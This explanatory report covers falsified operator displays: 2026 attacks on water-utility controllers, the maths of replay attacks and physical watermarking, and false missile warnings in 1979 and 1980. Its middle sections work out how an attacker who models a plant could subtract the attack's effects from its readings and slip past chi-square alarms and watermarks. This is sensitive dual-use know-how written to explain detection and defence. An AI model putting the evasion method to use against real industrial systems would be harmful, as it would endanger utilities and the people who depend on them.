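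The government agencies attribute the 2026 campaign to an Iranian-affiliated group and mention CyberAv3ngers as the source of similar earlier attacks, while Unit 42 attributes all of these attacks to CyberAv3ngers. The two investigations clearly concern the same machines. A news summary of the research, IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), lists five of the attackers' servers, and all five also appear in the FBI's lists. The overlap is weaker support than it looks, because Unit 42 may have started from the addresses the FBI had published.

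The claim that attackers silenced alarms calls for the same caution, because the public evidence for it consists of what a few US agencies found at victims they haven't named. Unit 42 also wrote that the attackers had degraded alarms and caused a loss of view and control, but according to IntelFusions, it was citing reports from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which is one of the agencies behind the joint advisory.

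Unit 42 adds the most detail on the group's preparation. Over 18 months the group built up and rotated more than 65 rented servers. On a single day in November 2025, nine of them sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations, from enough different addresses to avoid setting off the usual warnings. The group needed no malware of its own. Unit 42 thinks the group probably connected with commercial software that engineers use to program controllers, so its traffic could have passed for authorised work. Between March and June 2026, one workstation gained tools for another kind of industrial equipment roughly every month. The last was a gateway to the supervisory systems behind the operators' screens.

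The FBI associates one server with the attackers only from July 2026, but IntelFusions reports that they had controlled it since January 2024, so defenders could have been two and a half years behind.

The shift from defacement to tampering with safety controls was probably less clear-cut than Unit 42's summary suggests, because the attackers were already replacing controller programs in the campaign that began in 2023. By 2026, they seem to have begun interfering with alarms and safe limits at some victims without leaving a slogan. They could do this using commercial software against badly protected equipment, whereas Stuxnet's makers had needed detailed knowledge of one plant.

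### The lockouts of July 2026

While the agencies were updating their advisory, a much more conspicuous wave of attacks hit American water utilities. Vicens (2026) reported in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* that the wave targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, attackers hit systems in at least seven states within about a week. CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems targeted by malicious activity during the month, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*.

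These intruders locked the operators out. According to CISA, they changed the passwords on some controllers and disconnected others by changing their network addresses. Some places had to tell residents to boil their water, and some utilities ran their equipment by hand for a sustained period. The attacks caused loss of view, often with loss of control, and the victims could tell that something had happened. Minnesota's IT agency disclosed the attacks one day after they ended.

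The July lockouts and the false-display campaign both involved exposed controllers at water utilities, but that doesn't make them one campaign, and it isn't clear that the same people were responsible. Vicens noted a resemblance to earlier attacks that officials had attributed to Iranian-affiliated hackers. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a government memo to the water industry also mentioned Iran but contained no direct evidence of a link to the Minnesota attacks.

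The lockouts help explain why so few attackers bother with deception. Changing a password was enough to make a town boil its water. An attacker who wants disruption or publicity gains little from spending weeks on a convincing false display, and may even lose by it if nobody notices the attack.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026 five US agencies warned that one or more other groups were preparing to attack Siemens S7 controllers. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes scripts that the attackers wrote with the help of AI and disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The listed targets include newer models built for safety functions, as well as the S7-300 and S7-400 series, which contain both controllers that Stuxnet attacked.

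The disguise was meant to get past security staff and had nothing to do with the readings on an operator's screen. The agencies report no false displays. They think the attackers were exploring and testing to prepare for later disruption, but they don't name anyone.

The agencies think AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write working tools of this kind. That makes it easier to get into a controller and change values there. It is less clear how much AI helps with a convincing deception, which is difficult mainly because the attacker must know the particular plant, including which values move together, how much they normally fluctuate and what the staff would find odd. But the attackers in both 2026 cases were collecting material that can teach an outsider about a plant. The Iranian-affiliated group copied project files, and the group behind the AI-written scripts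 used its access to study its targets' systems. A model that can write control software can probably also explain it, so learning about a plant may be getting easier too. No public case shows an attacker using AI to build a false display.

### Has faithful replay stayed rare?

These cases might suggest that replaying a plant's recorded readings to its operators has stayed rare, while cruder concealment has spread. The first claim fits the known cases well. Stuxnet's pressure attack is the one clear example of such replay, and even there the evidence is the malware's code. None of the later attackers discussed here is known to have done the same.

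It is less certain that concealment has spread, because the evidence comes almost entirely from one campaign in 2026, and the agencies haven't said publicly how many victims it had. Triton and the relay tool of 2016 offer some support, since both targeted protection that the operators believed they had, but Triton's makers never got as far as using it and the relay tool didn't work. Locking people out, by contrast, has plainly spread. In a single month of 2026, intruders targeted far more utilities than the agencies have ever linked to false displays.

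Most of these attackers had no use for replay, so its rarity also doesn't show that it is hard. The power cuts in Ukraine took effect within minutes, and CyberAv3ngers wanted credit for its work in 2023. Replay suits an attacker who needs to do damage over months to a victim who could stop it at any time. Few attackers are in that position, and those who are tend to be states with money and patience.

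The public record makes replay attacks look rarer than they are because they are harder to detect than other attacks. Operators notice defacement immediately and a lockout usually within hours, but investigators find a good replay attack only if it fails in some way. They discovered Stuxnet because later versions spread too widely, and Triton because it tripped a shutdown. If investigators recognised only one in ten replay attacks, the single known case would be about what one would expect from ten real ones. The true fraction can't be worked out from public evidence, but it must be lower for replay than for defacement.

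The bias is probably strongest for recent years. Analysts took more than five years to explain the copy of Stuxnet's pressure attack that somebody uploaded in 2007, so malware planted in 2022 could easily still be unrecognized. Even conspicuous attacks took time to count. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) describes reports emerging state by state for months before any federal agency gave a figure for the wave. CISA also warned that some of the modems connecting controllers to the internet were undocumented and missing from routine scans, and a utility can't search the records of a connection it doesn't know about.

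Vague labels could also conceal replay attacks. The joint advisory of 2026 puts every kind of tampering with a screen under "data manipulation", so the published text would look the same if one of the victims had been shown recorded readings. A large number of destructive replay attacks would still be hard to hide for sixteen years, because serious damage leaves wreckage for engineers to examine and security companies have a strong incentive to publicise a second Stuxnet. A few slow attacks would not be hard to hide at plants where equipment often fails anyway.

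The table sorts the cases by what the attackers did to the operators' view. Triton and the 2016 relay tool fit no category exactly, but they appear under suppressed alarms because both attacked a protection that would have been missing, without warning, when the operators needed it. The table omits the AI-written scripts because nobody has reported what, if anything, they did to a display.

| Type | Case | What operators saw | What was true | How the gap came to light |
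|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stuxnet, pressure attack (sample from 2007) | Normal pressures, according to the code | Pressure rising in the centrifuges | Analysts studied the code years later |
| Stale values | Stuxnet, speed attack (2009) | A constant rotor speed, if any screen showed it | Commands for speeds far too high, then far too low | The malware spread and analysts took it apart |
| Altered values | Iranian-affiliated campaign (2026) | False data, details unpublished | Unpublished | Agencies worked with disrupted victims, according to the FBI |
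| Suppressed alarms | Iranian-affiliated campaign (2026) | No alarm | Alarm and shutdown logic disabled | Agencies found changes to project files |
| Suppressed alarms (attempted) | Ukraine, relay tool (2016) | Probably nothing about the relays | Relays still working, because the tool failed | Analysts re-examined the malware |
| Suppressed alarms (possible aim) | Triton (2017) | A normal process | Process normal, safety controllers compromised | The intruders tripped a shutdown, twice |
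| Loss of view | Ukraine (2015) | Their own cursor opening breakers, then dead workstations | Breakers open, as shown | Operators saw it happen |
| Loss of view | Ukraine (2016) | A blackout, with computers wiped | Breakers open | The power went out |
| Loss of view | US water lockouts (July 2026) | Controllers they couldn't log in to or reach | Passwords and network addresses changed | Operators lost access |
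| Open defacement | Unitronics (2023) | A political message | Device compromised, in some cases with its program replaced | The attackers announced it |

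## Can a replayed signal be detected from the data alone?

A replayed signal can sometimes be detected from the data alone. If an attacker records every reading from a steadily running plant and plays the recording back, a standard statistical alarm often won't detect the replay. Defenders can do better by adding small random changes to the plant's commands and checking that the readings change in response. This makes the plant run a little less well, and it fails against an attacker who understands the plant well enough. The method is also hard to apply to missile warning, because a satellite that only detects heat sends out nothing for a missile to respond to.

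### An alarm that predicts each reading

The basic result dates from 2009, when the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed attacks that take over a plant's sensors. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compared such an attack to intruders recording a security video and replaying it during a break-in. Mo and Sinopoli asked whether a computer with an exact model of the plant would detect a replay better than a guard who knows only roughly what the corridor should look like.

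The alarm they studied is much stricter than an ordinary one, which only checks that a value is within its permitted range. This alarm compares each reading with a prediction. If a tank held two metres of water and the pump has just added ten centimetres, the next reading should be about 2.1 metres, but rarely exactly that, because the sensor is noisy and the water moves. A program called a Kalman filter predicts the reading, then corrects its estimate of the water level by a fraction of the error. The controller uses the corrected estimate to choose the next command. The chi-square alarm adds up the squares of the recent errors, scaled by their normal size, and goes off if the total passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate.

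Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, set out the mathematics. Time runs in steps, numbered k, and two equations describe the plant:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

Here x is the true state of the plant, u is the command and y is the reading. A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B the effect of a command, and C what the sensors measure. The terms w and v are random, with w representing disturbances in the plant and v noise in the sensors. In a large plant these letters stand for lists and tables of numbers (vectors and matrices), but for a single tank each is one number. The plant is linear, so doubling a cause doubles its effect.

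The filter's prediction of the state is x̂ₖ, and its prediction error is zₖ = yₖ − Cx̂ₖ. The filter corrects its prediction by adding Kzₖ, where K is a fixed gain. The controller multiplies the result by another fixed gain, L, to get the command uₖ = L(x̂ₖ + Kzₖ). The alarm sums zᵀV⁻¹z over a window of recent readings, where V is the covariance of the errors during normal operation. With one sensor, each term is the squared error divided by its usual variance, so it averages 1 when nothing is wrong.

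### Why the recording passes

Yaghooti and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and replace all the sensor data and can send the plant any command. Putting the equations for the filter and the controller together gives the next prediction:

x̂ₖ₊₁ = (A+BL)(I−KC)x̂ₖ + (A+BL)Kyₖ

I is the identity matrix, which is 1 for a single tank. The right-hand side contains only the previous prediction and the latest reading, not the true state of the plant or the attacker's harmful command. The controller's own commands don't reveal the attack, because the controller is also reacting to the recording and so issues commands that suit the recorded readings.

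During the replay, the filter receives the same readings as it did during the recording, but it starts from a different prediction. If d is the initial gap between the two predictions and M is (A+BL)(I−KC), the gap is Md after one step, M²d after two, and so on. If M is stable (for a single number, between −1 and 1), the gap shrinks toward zero. The filter ends up repeating the predictions it made during the recording, with the same errors, which were normal. From then on, the alarm is no more likely to go off than on an ordinary day.

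In a simple example, this happens within a few readings. If A, B and C are 1, both kinds of noise have a variance of 1, and the controller weights squared deviations and squared commands equally, the standard equations give K = 0.618 and L = −0.618, so M is 0.382 × 0.382, or 0.146. If the filter's prediction starts 10 units away from the recording, the gap is about 1.5 after one reading, 0.2 after two and 0.03 after three. Ordinary prediction errors are around 1.6, so the alarm can detect the replay only in the first reading or two.

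If M is unstable, the gap grows until the alarm goes off. This can happen in larger plants, but not in a plant with a single state and a controller of this standard kind, because both factors in M are then smaller than 1. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to make M unstable on purpose: an attacker could then destabilise the whole system merely by replaying old readings.

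### Clues a recording can leave

The result applies to one kind of alarm and a plant in a steady state, so it doesn't show that every replay is undetectable. For instance, a short loop such as Stuxnet's 21 seconds should be fairly easy to catch, because noisy readings almost never repeat exactly. The attacker can avoid this by making a longer recording.

A replay may also be detectable when it starts, because the recording may not match what the plant was doing a moment earlier. But Chen and colleagues describe how a skilled attacker could avoid this mismatch in a plant with regular cycles by waiting until the live readings resemble the start of the recording.

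*Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) explores another passive test, based on spectral estimation, which measures how a signal's strength is spread across frequencies. The test applies to systems whose commands and readings travel over noisy channels, and the paper demonstrates it with a numerical example. Most later research has instead pursued Mo and Sinopoli's remedy, which changes the data so that a recording goes out of date.

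### Adding a watermark

Computer security has long had a defence against replayed messages. One party sends a random number, called a nonce, and the other must include it in the reply, which proves that the reply is new. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe a physical watermark as the same idea applied to a machine. The defender adds a small secret random signal to each command. In a water tank, this would make the pump run slightly faster or slower than it otherwise would, and the water level would change in response.

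Unlike live readings, a recording contains the response to old random changes instead of the latest ones. The filter predicts the readings using the changes the defender has just made. During a replay, its errors grow because the recording lacks the movements the filter predicts and contains others caused by the old watermark.

The formulas in Yaghooti and colleagues' paper show what this gains and costs in the example above. If the watermark has variance s, the average alarm term during a replay, once the initial gap has gone, is

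1 + 2s / (V(1−M²))

V is 2.618 here, so a watermark of variance 0.1 raises the average alarm term from 1 to about 1.08. The watermark also worsens control performance, measured as the average squared deviation plus the average squared command. Without a watermark, this sum is 1.789 + 0.447 = 2.236. A watermark of variance s adds 2.618s, so a variance of 0.1 increases the sum by about 12 percent. A variance of 1 raises the average alarm term to about 1.78, which is much easier to spot, but more than doubles the sum.

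A rise from 1 to 1.08 is very hard to see in noisy data. If engineers accept a one percent chance of a false alarm each time they test a window of readings, then by a rough calculation the chi-square alarm would need a window of about 1,900 readings to catch the replay half the time. At one reading a second, that is over half an hour. With the stronger watermark, the alarm would need fewer than 30 readings.

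The chi-square alarm uses only the size of the errors. Because the defender knows the watermark, they can also check whether the errors follow it, which should happen only during a replay. In the example, this would cut the number of readings needed from 1,900 to roughly 140. Weerakkody and colleagues describe a related test, which simulates the plant with the same watermark and checks whether the real readings rise and fall with the simulated ones.

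They also tried a watermark on a simulated system of four connected water tanks with two pumps and two level sensors. Averaging over 1,000 trials, they plotted detection against control cost for watermarks that raised that cost by 10 to 100 percent. Larger watermarks improved detection and worsened control, as in the example. A plant's owner would have to accept the worse control all the time, even if no attack ever came.

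Taking readings more often doesn't necessarily help. Yaghooti and colleagues proved that an alarm of this kind loses its ability to detect a replay as the time between readings shrinks towards zero, because each reading becomes noisier and the noise hides the watermark. Very infrequent readings make control worse. The best rate is somewhere in between, and it may differ from the one an engineer would choose for control alone.

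The watermark also has to stay secret. Weerakkody and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read the defender's commands as the controller sends them. That assumption would have failed at Natanz, because the malware on the valve controller handled every signal in both directions. A separate, uninfected computer could still have detected a plain recording, which would not have contained the right response to the watermark. But malware in that position could have read the watermark and, with a good enough model, calculated a suitable response. It is also hard to add small random variations to the commands for valves that mostly stay open or shut.

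### Robots and other nonlinear machines

Real machines are rarely linear. Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to nonlinear machines in March 2026 and found that the plain alarm can fail there too. If the program that estimates the machine's state tends to depend less on its starting point over time, a replay may cause only a brief disturbance at the start.

One test used a simulated robot arm with one joint and started the replay 70 seconds into the run. Without a watermark, the alarm signal never reached its threshold. Two watermarks were then tried, one from a chaotic system (which follows fixed rules but never repeats) and one that switched at random between two values every tenth of a second. A watermark with a regular cycle would be unsuitable because the recorded response could match the current one.

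The table shows the share of replays detected in 1,000 runs and the average delay before the alarm. Chen and colleagues set two limits on how much the watermark could disturb the arm. They also compared an initial design with one in which they adjusted the controller, estimator and watermark together.

| Watermark | Permitted disturbance | Initial design | Adjusted design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | Larger | 100%, 3.79 s | 100%, 1.92 s |
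| Chaotic | Smaller | 87.4%, 10.28 s | 97.3%, 8.34 s |
| Random, two values | Larger | 100%, 1.22 s | 100%, 0.66 s |
| Random, two values | Smaller | 69.5%, 13.15 s | 99.6%, 6.01 s |

The adjusted design did especially well when little disturbance was allowed, so some of the drawbacks of a watermark come from adding it to a controller not designed for it. But in both designs, the slowest detections under the tighter disturbance limit took almost 30 seconds. The simulated attacker also knew nothing about the arm or the watermark, which is the easiest kind of attacker to catch.

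### Replayed signals in a real reactor's data

A passive test is more likely to detect a replay when the plant's state is changing or when the attacker falsifies only some of the readings. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, studied both conditions with data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. PUR-1 produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat, but its fully digital instruments and controls make it useful for this work.

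In one scenario, an operator presses the emergency shutdown button and the control rods drop into the core. The attacker has recorded 20 seconds of steady operation and plays it five times in a row, so some of the instruments still indicate high power for 100 seconds. This is a replay used for fabrication, because it makes a reactor that has shut down safely look as if it has failed to.

Vasili and colleagues chose nine signals from more than 2,000 and made six versions of the attack. The simplest falsified only the neutron count. Each later version falsified one more signal, until the sixth falsified the neutron count, the power, the neutron flux and the positions of all three control rods. The three remaining signals, which indicate whether each rod is moving in, moving out or holding still, were always genuine.

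To find the false signals, Vasili and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal data and rebuild it. They initially trained it on 47 complete runs of the reactor, and also had recordings of 24 emergency shutdowns. The autoencoder rebuilds data poorly when they don't fit the usual patterns, and a second program estimates how much each signal contributed to the error at each moment. They report that in all six versions, the method identified the number of replayed signals and the length of the replay with at least 95 percent accuracy.

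This is stronger evidence than most in the field, which relies heavily on simulated plants with tidy noise. The method needs no watermark. It works because the signals contradict one another, as when one shows a rod moving in while another shows its position unchanged. The experiment deliberately withheld from the attacker the three signals that would have removed this contradiction, so it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker had them. Such an attack might still leave traces. Vasili and colleagues mention earlier work on an industrial process in which falsifying every signal produced clearly distinguishable patterns.

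Which signals an attacker controls can matter more than how many. An earlier method tested on PUR-1 predicted one critical signal and raised an alarm when the actual value differed from the prediction. The method depended on the attacker not knowing which signal it predicted, so an attacker who falsified that signal could have defeated it.

More generally, Weerakkody and colleagues' equations imply that an attacker who wants to push a plant off course without any trace has to falsify every sensor that would register the change. If only two sensors would register it, falsifying those two is enough, even if the plant has a hundred others. If either one is left unfalsified, it can expose the attack.

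### An attacker with a good model

Replay appeals to attackers because they can use it without understanding the plant. An attacker who understands the plant can instead keep the live readings and remove only the evidence of the attack from them.

In the single-number example, suppose the attacker secretly adds 0.5 to every command. After 20 steps the true state is 10 units higher than it should be. The attacker uses the model to calculate the effect of each extra command and subtracts it from the readings, taking 0.5 from the first affected reading, 1.0 from the next and so on. The control room then receives exactly the readings the sensors would have shown without the attack, including the real noise and the correct response to the latest watermark, so neither the chi-square alarm nor the watermark check can detect the attack. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that watermarking fails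 whenever the distortion in the prediction errors doesn't depend on the defender's commands.

This kind of attack is much harder than a replay. The attacker must alter commands and readings as they pass, and any error in the model leaves a discrepancy in the data that can grow with the damage. But the necessary knowledge isn't always secret, since it may follow from basic physics or come from an insider. Stuxnet's builders, who reportedly tested their weapon on replica centrifuges, would have been well placed to get that knowledge.

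Watermarks can still limit some attackers who do more than replay. Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* considers a plant with one command and one sensor, where an attacker controls the sensor and can make it report anything. If the device that carries out the commands adds a random signal whose values the attacker can't know, the attacker can't distort the reports significantly without detection. The signal's secrecy and the attacker's lack of a true reading to start from both matter. In the subtraction attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the watermark because the true reading already contains the response to it.

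Weerakkody and colleagues propose a further defence, called a moving target. The defender attaches extra components with their own sensors to the plant, and keeps changing how they behave according to a secret sequence. Even an attacker who knows the original plant perfectly can't predict how the extra components will react to the sabotage. In a simulation with the four water tanks, an attacker who knew only the statistics behind the sequence was easy to catch, but one who knew the sequence itself changed the water levels considerably and stayed completely hidden. The defence therefore depends on keeping the sequence secret, and somebody has to build and maintain the extra equipment.

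Encrypting the readings would stop many attacks on the network, but it wouldn't remove the need for physical tests, because an attacker who heats a temperature sensor falsifies the measurement before it is encrypted.

### Radar can send a challenge, but an infrared satellite mostly can't

The research described above is about plants and machines, so applying it to missile warning is an untested inference. A watermark requires an action chosen by the defender, a physical response, and a sensor that measures the response. The crew of a warning system can't command an approaching missile, so they can't use an ordinary watermark.

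A radar is an active sensor, which sends out pulses and measures their echoes. If its operators varied the timing or shape of the pulses in a secret random pattern, a recording of yesterday's echoes would carry yesterday's pattern, and the receiver could reject it. A matching pattern would show that the echo was fresh, though not necessarily that it came from a missile. A device in the air that picked up each pulse and sent back a delayed copy would pass the test.

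The check would also have to take place close to the receiver, because the pattern of the pulses is lost once a radar site turns its echoes into a track with a position and a speed. Genuine tracks would no longer contain a watermark, so the check could not distinguish them from a false track that entered the system after that point.

An infrared satellite is a passive sensor. It sends nothing towards the rocket it observes, so its operators have no echo to check for a secret pattern. They could instead shift the camera's direction slightly at random, or shine a coded light at the satellite from a known place on the ground, and check that the image changed accordingly. That might expose someone replaying an old image from a quiet period to conceal a launch. Clouds and sunlight in the replayed image might also expose it, since they would be wrong for the time of day.

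These substitutes would do little against a fabricated launch. An attacker who added a bright spot to the live image would leave the clouds, camera movements and coded light unchanged, just as the attacker in the subtraction example leaves the watermark intact. The chi-square alarm wouldn't help either, because it would go off for both a real missile and a convincing false one. In a plant, a large departure from the prediction is a sign that something is wrong with the plant or the data, but a real launch is also a large departure from the predicted background.

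## How could a missile-warning console come to show a false picture?

A missile-warning crew looks at the output of several computers, so a fault or an intruder in any of them could put a false picture on the screen. In November 1979, test data caused American screens to show Soviet missiles that did not exist, and in June 1980 a failed chip did the same. Crews recognised the warnings as false within minutes, mainly because they could get sensor data that hadn't passed through the faulty equipment. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that a hostile intrusion has falsified the display on a nuclear warning console.

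### From the sensors to the President

The 2011 military instruction that Hayes examined describes in detail the route the data takes, although some of the equipment has probably changed since. Infrared satellites send their data through ground relay stations to a control station at Buckley, in Colorado. Computers there combine the data into reports of possible launches, which go on to the warning centres. A second station runs in parallel, but only one of the two has the lead at any time.

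Buckley supplies two warning networks. The strategic network warns the President of an attack on North America, and the theatre network warns US forces abroad of shorter-range missiles. Theatre commanders have so little time to react that they accept more false reports to get warnings sooner. In peacetime an operator must take two actions to release a theatre report, which guards against accidental release, but in a crisis the site commander can cut this to one. Hayes points out that the two networks share satellites and ground stations, so a fault or cyberattack there could affect both.

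Radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain each track objects and send reports by a separate route from the satellites'. The radar and satellite reports meet at a correlation centre, where staff and computers match them up. A communications processor handles the incoming messages. The same report may travel over both a fast path and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so the processor discards the second copy to avoid counting one missile twice. Two paths make a report more likely to get through, but both end at the same processor.

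NORAD's commander then assesses the threat. The warning also goes to STRATCOM, the command responsible for US nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which Cortino and Murphy describe as the main hub supporting the President.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that the command centres see the combined data as maps and dashboards, and that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. They inferred parts of their account from open sources because so much about the network is secret. Under the 2011 instruction, a single sensor site can notify the command centres, so the alert they describe must come later than the first report. A false report from one source could therefore reach a screen before anyone had confirmed it.

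The table shows where data from different sensors pass through the same equipment, and how crews might get round it.

| Stage | What passes through it | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite control station | Infrared satellite data for both warning networks | The parallel station, and units abroad that (in 2011) received some satellite data directly |
| Radar site | Data from that site only | Other radars, and the satellites |
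| Communications processor and correlation centre | Satellite and radar reports | Spoken reports from the sensor sites |
| Links from NORAD to other command posts | NORAD's analysis of all the sensors | In 1980, direct feeds from the satellites and some radars, and the telephone |

If the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground base in Colorado, stop working, sensor crews report events to the warning centre by voice, a procedure the military calls "voice tell". A false display wouldn't trigger this procedure, but an officer with doubts could still telephone a sensor site. The call would help only if the site's own data were correct.

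*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report on the false alarms of 1980, describes four main command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon centre, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent data directly to all four, so the other three posts could compare that data with NORAD's analysis of it. The remaining sensors, including the radars that watched for missiles from the Soviet Union, reported only to NORAD.

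Any doubtful event led to a conference call. In the first half of 1980, the posts held 2,159 routine calls, about twelve a day, and another 69 about possible threats to North America. The next level up was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers, followed by a missile attack conference, which would include the President. As of October 1980, nobody had called a missile attack conference.

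### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing new software with a simulated Soviet attack. According to U.S. Space Force, NORAD planned to run the test on an off-line backup system. But the simulation got into the live system, which automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false attack to test software that had somehow moved onto the live display. It calls the common account, that somebody loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. A review board investigated the cause for about four months, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

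NORAD's staff didn't immediately recognise the attack as false, probably because its makers had designed it to resemble a real one. They began the procedures for a mass raid, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a memo to President Carter, which is in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979).

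Staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed problems in less than a minute because some sensor data reached them directly. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites, their links and the radars were all working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's screen showed more than 200 on their way.

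The crews knew the sensors were working, which mattered because a blank satellite display is strong evidence against a mass launch only if the satellite and its link are working. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that officers reviewed the satellites' raw data and checked with the radars, though it repeats the story of the training tape. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also describes the radar sites reporting to the warning centre that they saw no attack.

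Brown told Carter that the conference had identified the warning as false within six minutes of the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that there was no attack. The two counts may start or stop at different moments. By either count, the crews needed a large part of the ten minutes or less that a President might have to decide. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the President's emergency command plane, without him on board. According to Brown, no US nuclear forces went on higher alert.

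The crews also had some luck. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, which made people more sceptical, and that the situation would have been much more serious if communications had failed or the radars had picked up unrelated launches. Such a coincidence was possible. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be on a path that could reach the United States. That launch alone, with no false data in the computers, led to a threat assessment conference.

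The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the episode in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). By then the Air Force had set up a separate test centre for $16 million, so that nobody would need to test software on the live system. This should prevent the same accident, but it wouldn't stop an intruder already inside the live computers from running a similar simulation.

### The failed chip of June 1980

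At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

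The error arose in the filler messages that NORAD constantly sent the other posts to show that the communication lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A bad chip in the equipment that assembled them changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, so different posts saw different numbers.

NORAD analyzed the sensor data correctly, and the error entered afterward. But NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so the staff with the fullest view of the sensors couldn't see the false warning their own equipment was producing.

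Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for concluding within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing significantly different things. A careful attacker could have avoided the last two clues by sending every post data showing the same plausible attack. The sensor data would then have been the only sign of the deception, unless the attacker had falsified them too.

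The incident continued after all the posts were convinced that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The whole incident lasted about half an hour.

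A similar error had already occurred on 28 May, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter. That false warning lasted six seconds, and staff immediately dismissed it. After the 3 June error, engineers added software to recognise the problem if it came back, and NORAD then ran the same equipment in the same arrangement to find the cause. On 6 June the false missiles returned, the new software didn't immediately identify them, and SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't get it to fail again in tests.

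GAO put more weight on the software, which had too few checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD changed the filler message so it no longer looked like an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of what it sent to the other posts. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from each message that lets the receiver detect accidental changes. That check would do little against an intruder who could write the message, because the intruder could also calculate a matching number.

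Other changes would also help against an attacker. SAC's duty officers had been told to send crews to their aircraft at any sign of attack, but now they usually had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's first. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski told Carter that a secure telephone line would stay open between the centres so that staff could override a false computer warning sooner. To sustain a false warning, an attacker would then have had to falsify the direct data and also mislead or cut off the people on the phone.

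Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The evidence supports Hart and Goldwater on the risk of a launch, since nobody had called the conference that would include the President. It also supports GAO's concern about smaller steps, since a faulty chip led SAC to start its bombers' engines twice in four days.

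False data entered the warning system at a different point in each accident. In 1979 the false data were in NORAD's main computer system, so NORAD and the posts that relied on it saw the same detailed picture of an attack. In 1980 the error came after NORAD's analysis, so NORAD could contradict it at once. Both errors arose downstream of the satellites and radars, so neither accident shows what crews would have done if the sensor data had been false, or if someone had altered them at a control station that fed every command post.

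### Did Israel feed Syria a false picture in 2007?

Israel's 2007 air raid on Syria is the closest case to a deliberate false picture on a military warning screen, but the deception is unconfirmed. On 6 September, Israeli aircraft attacked a suspected nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, and Syrian air defences apparently did not detect them arriving or leaving. One explanation is that Israel had blinded the air-defence network or fed it false data.

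The claim goes back to the trade magazine *Aviation Week*. *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry in an online collection kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, cites a 3 October 2007 post by David Fulghum on the magazine's blog. ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* appears to preserve the magazine's text. It attributes the claim to people in the US aerospace industry and retired military officials, all unnamed, who "indicated" that Israel had used technology like Suter, an American system for attacking enemy networks from the air.

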